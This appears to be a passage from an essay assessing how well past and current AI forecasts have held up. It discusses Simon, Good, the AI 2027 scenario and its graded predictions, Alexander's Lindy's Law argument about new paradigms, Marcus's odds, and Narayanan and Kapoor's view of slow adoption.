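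Muehlhauser also defends Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. This is only a partial defence, because Simon meant that it would still make economic sense to employ people in those jobs. His claim about what machines could technically do was as bold as it sounds.

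The best evidence for Muehlhauser's view is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Only 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 32 per cent expected them in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent in more than 50. The joke about twenty years therefore fits about a quarter of them. The survey came late in the boom, when some optimism had already faded, and nobody has found an earlier one. Even so, the few who made bold public predictions clearly did not speak for the whole field.

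The second boom was even less about human-level AI, for which Muehlhauser found only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992. Muehlhauser attributes the hype of the 1980s mainly to hopes for profitable expert systems. Those hopes failed too, but their failure is little evidence about whether people can predict superhuman machines.

Some critics of the first boom were right for good reasons. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI methods of the day in a report for the RAND Corporation. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak but was impressed by it. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, suggested in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different kind of computer, in which components worked in groups and no single one had a simple job, which is a fair description of a neural network. But he also wrote in 1963 that he did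 not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve nets within a decade or two, and he was right about that too. Criticism of a specific method seems to have been a better guide than the general mood.

More recent forecasts have also been too cautious. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares forecasts for particular tasks with the dates when AI achieved them. Forecasters expected AI to write simple sorting programs in 2026, but it did so in 2021. They were too optimistic about laundry, which they expected AI to fold as well as the best people by mid-2021, when it still could not.

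The journalist Dylan Matthews once thought that several acquaintances were making a bad bet by devoting their careers to AI. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he admits that the bet succeeded beyond anything he had imagined. The people he names became prominent because they were right, so they are not a fair sample of enthusiasts. But their success is a reason to judge forecasters by their own records, since Simon's mistake in 1957 is weak evidence about someone who started work in 2013.

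### Dated forecasts of takeoff in the strict sense

Few people have put a date on machines that surpass humans and improve themselves. The British mathematician I. J. Good did so repeatedly, and Muehlhauser collected his forecasts. The later ones in this table come from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, and from Kurzweil:

| Forecaster | Said in | Date given | Years ahead |
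|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1959 | About 1979 (range 1972 to 1989) | 20 |
| Good | 1962 | 1978 | 16 |
| Good | 1970 | About 1994, give or take 10 years | 24 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Between 2005 and 2030 | 12 to 37 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI in 2029, the "singularity" in 2045 | 24 and 40 |

Good first forecast a "really useful artificial brain" that people could use to design a better one. Between 1962 and 1970, he pushed his date back by sixteen years. All of his dates have passed, but Vinge's period runs until 2030 and Kurzweil's first deadline is 2029. The record of such forecasts is therefore too short to support a strong conclusion, though it gives reason to be wary of Good's method, which he called a guess.

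In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found that many forecasts of ten years or more in other fields were also too vague to judge.

### How AI 2027 has done so far

The scenario *AI 2027* is easier to judge because it gives numbers for each stage. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, published it with co-authors in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

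In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project checked its own forecasts. It had predicted that the best score on a programming test would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue slightly beat the forecast, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. Overall, the group estimated that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

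At that pace, each month of the scenario takes about a month and a half (1 / 0.65). January 2027 was 21 months after publication, so the events the scenario sets in that month would happen after 32 months, in late 2027. The end of the scenario's takeoff would slip from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029.

The 65 per cent figure depends on how the authors combined their results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66 per cent, while averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The authors preferred the lower result, which suggests that they were not trying to make themselves look good.

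In August 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that AI progress was running at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in its scenario. It also admitted that the scenario was clearly wrong about China, which had not merged its AI companies into one national project. *Situational Awareness*, another essay from the same circle, predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of that essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as still undecided.

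The authors' expectations changed considerably in the meantime. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports that they had pushed their forecast for fully autonomous programming back to the early 2030s. Then, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI counts as an automated coder if a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. In November, METR's visit to Anthropic persuaded Lifland and colleagues that an even more capable system would probably arrive in 2027.

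Unlike Good's date, theirs has moved in both directions and in response to measurements. But the size of the swings shows how much the forecasts depend on a few numbers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. They subtract 1, to leave only the gain, and assume that the gain keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's inputs were a present speed of 2 times, a doubling every 5 months, and a speed of 20 times for the automated coder. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19:

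log₂(19) × 5 months = 4.25 × 5 months = 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. If the gain doubled every 10 months instead, the date would be early 2030. The inputs come largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff and the forecasters' own judgement, so nobody can rule out the slower rate.

One wrong input made a well-known earlier AI forecast much too late. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had based the forecast on trends in computing. According to a later review of her work, quoted in a reader's comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on spending and on the price of computation, but assumed that better algorithms would add 30 per cent a year to what the same computers could do. The true figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, the assumed rate gives a 3.7-fold improvement (1.3⁵) and the actual rate a 243-fold one (3⁵).

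Since August, the *AI 2027* forecasts have described what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically possible. If governments or companies slow it down, a missed date will no longer show that the forecast was wrong. This is a reasonable way to study policy, but it will make the forecasts' accuracy harder to judge.

### If AI needs another breakthrough

Many sceptics accept that language models are impressive but argue that human-level AI needs a new paradigm, which could be far off. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, answers them in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He grants that a new paradigm may be necessary and asks how long people should expect to wait for one.

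He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb for when nothing else is known: on average, a process will continue for about as long as it already has. His example in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* is a geyser with a sign saying that it last erupted 100,000 years ago. Somebody walking past has no reason to expect an eruption that afternoon. The usual reasoning is that people observe a process at a random point in its life. If *T* years have passed since the last breakthrough, then

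chance of another within *x* years = *x* / (*x* + *T*)

The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years before Alexander wrote. By his calculation, this formula gives a 50 per cent chance of another breakthrough of that size within nine years and a 25 per cent chance within three, since 3 / (3 + 9) is one quarter. For a breakthrough as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance is 50 per cent within sixteen years and 25 per cent within about five. He concludes that even someone who insists that human-level AI needs a new paradigm should allow a 25 per cent chance of one within three to five years, about when believers in language models expect human-level AI anyway.

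The same formula gives a 25 per cent chance of waiting more than 27 years for the first kind of breakthrough, or more than 48 for the second. Alexander does not mention this, but a sceptic could cite it just as fairly.

His own list of breakthroughs shows how little the formula can predict. The list has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and deep learning. In 1968 the formula would have given an even chance of another breakthrough within a year, but the next one came 42 years later. In 2009 it would have given a 2 per cent chance, and deep learning arrived within a year. These are the two worst years for the formula, though, and a few bad cases don't necessarily disprove a formula with such a wide range.

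Alexander considers two objections. The first is that new ideas may get harder to find, but he replies that the number of researchers is growing fast enough that it should more than compensate. The second is that the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but he thinks most of that time was spent building up computing power, which companies now have.

A more serious problem is that a breakthrough as big as the transformer might not be the one that human-level AI requires. If only one in three such breakthroughs were, the chance of getting the right one at the first attempt within three years would fall from 25 per cent to about 8. Alexander's calculation therefore doesn't show that human-level AI is near. But he could rightly reply that 8 per cent is still too high to ignore for something so important, so a missing paradigm is not a good reason to assume that human-level AI is safely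 far away.

He also claims that companies already have candidate paradigms waiting, and will try them after "a few months of confusion" if progress stalls. Events at the end of 2024 support him, since reasoning models were ready when the gains from pre-training slowed. The perceptron is a counterexample. Researchers knew by 1969 that they needed more layers, but had to wait until 1986 for backpropagation. The field had far fewer researchers and much slower computers then, so the wait would probably be shorter today.

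### Marcus's odds

Gary Marcus has long argued that language models need help from other methods. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, published before GPT-4 came out, he put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90 per cent and the chance that the answer includes symbols and rules at 80 per cent. Alexander put them at 60 and 34 per cent. Marcus had also offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that there would be no human-level AI by 2029, but Musk did not reply.

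Marcus could be accused of holding a view that can't be proved wrong. Today's models write and run programs, and he counts this as the mixture of language model and symbolic system he recommended. He himself wrote that if the first human-level AI were half one and half the other, both sides could claim victory. But he also said he would post a video admitting his mistake if a GPT-10 that was just a bigger GPT-3, with "no extra bells and whistles", could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives.

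No company has tested size alone, because they all added other features too. Marcus may be right that size alone would not have been enough, but this has delayed progress very little. His odds and Alexander's formula can both be right. A 10 per cent chance that no new paradigm is necessary, plus a quarter of the other 90 per cent, gives about one chance in three that a missing paradigm is no longer an obstacle three years from now, which is much more than most people would guess from the phrase "hitting a wall".

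His complaint about reliability does not depend on any of these odds, and it still stands.

### Slow adoption whatever the ability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different case for patience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products, and people and organisations adopting those products. They expect the effects on the economy to take decades, however fast the methods improve.

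They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little at first, when they only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rearranged the whole factory around production lines, which took nearly forty years from the first power stations. A hospital that buys AI similarly has to change its records, training, insurance and division of work. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, made a similar point to the Guardian about *AI 2027*, and Antena 3 quotes him on the "enormous inertia" of the real world.

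Narayanan and Kapoor can explain why so many of the earlier cases disappointed people even where the technology worked, and why companies' profits have so far changed less than their models' test scores. But AI can reach people faster than electricity did, because a power station needed wires to every building, while Apple could send Siri AI to millions of existing phones in one day. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who have access to a technology may still make little use of it. People can have a chatbot on their phones for years and ask it only for recipes, and a business gains little until it reorganises the work.

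The comparison with electricity is weakest inside AI companies, which can use their own models without first persuading an outside buyer such as a hospital board. If AI can speed up AI research enough, takeoff in the strict sense could begin while most other firms are still deciding what to buy. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that research has slow parts too, such as waiting for experiments, and METR did find that Anthropic's models were still mostly assisting people. But METR's evidence so far of a doubling in pace is more than anyone would have expected from the comparison with electricity.

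Slow adoption also gives hospitals little protection against criminals who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to spend on resilience, including better defences for computer systems, and they note that defenders can use the same models as attackers to find security holes. This approach works only if defenders adopt AI at least as quickly as attackers, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves count hospitals among the slow adopters.
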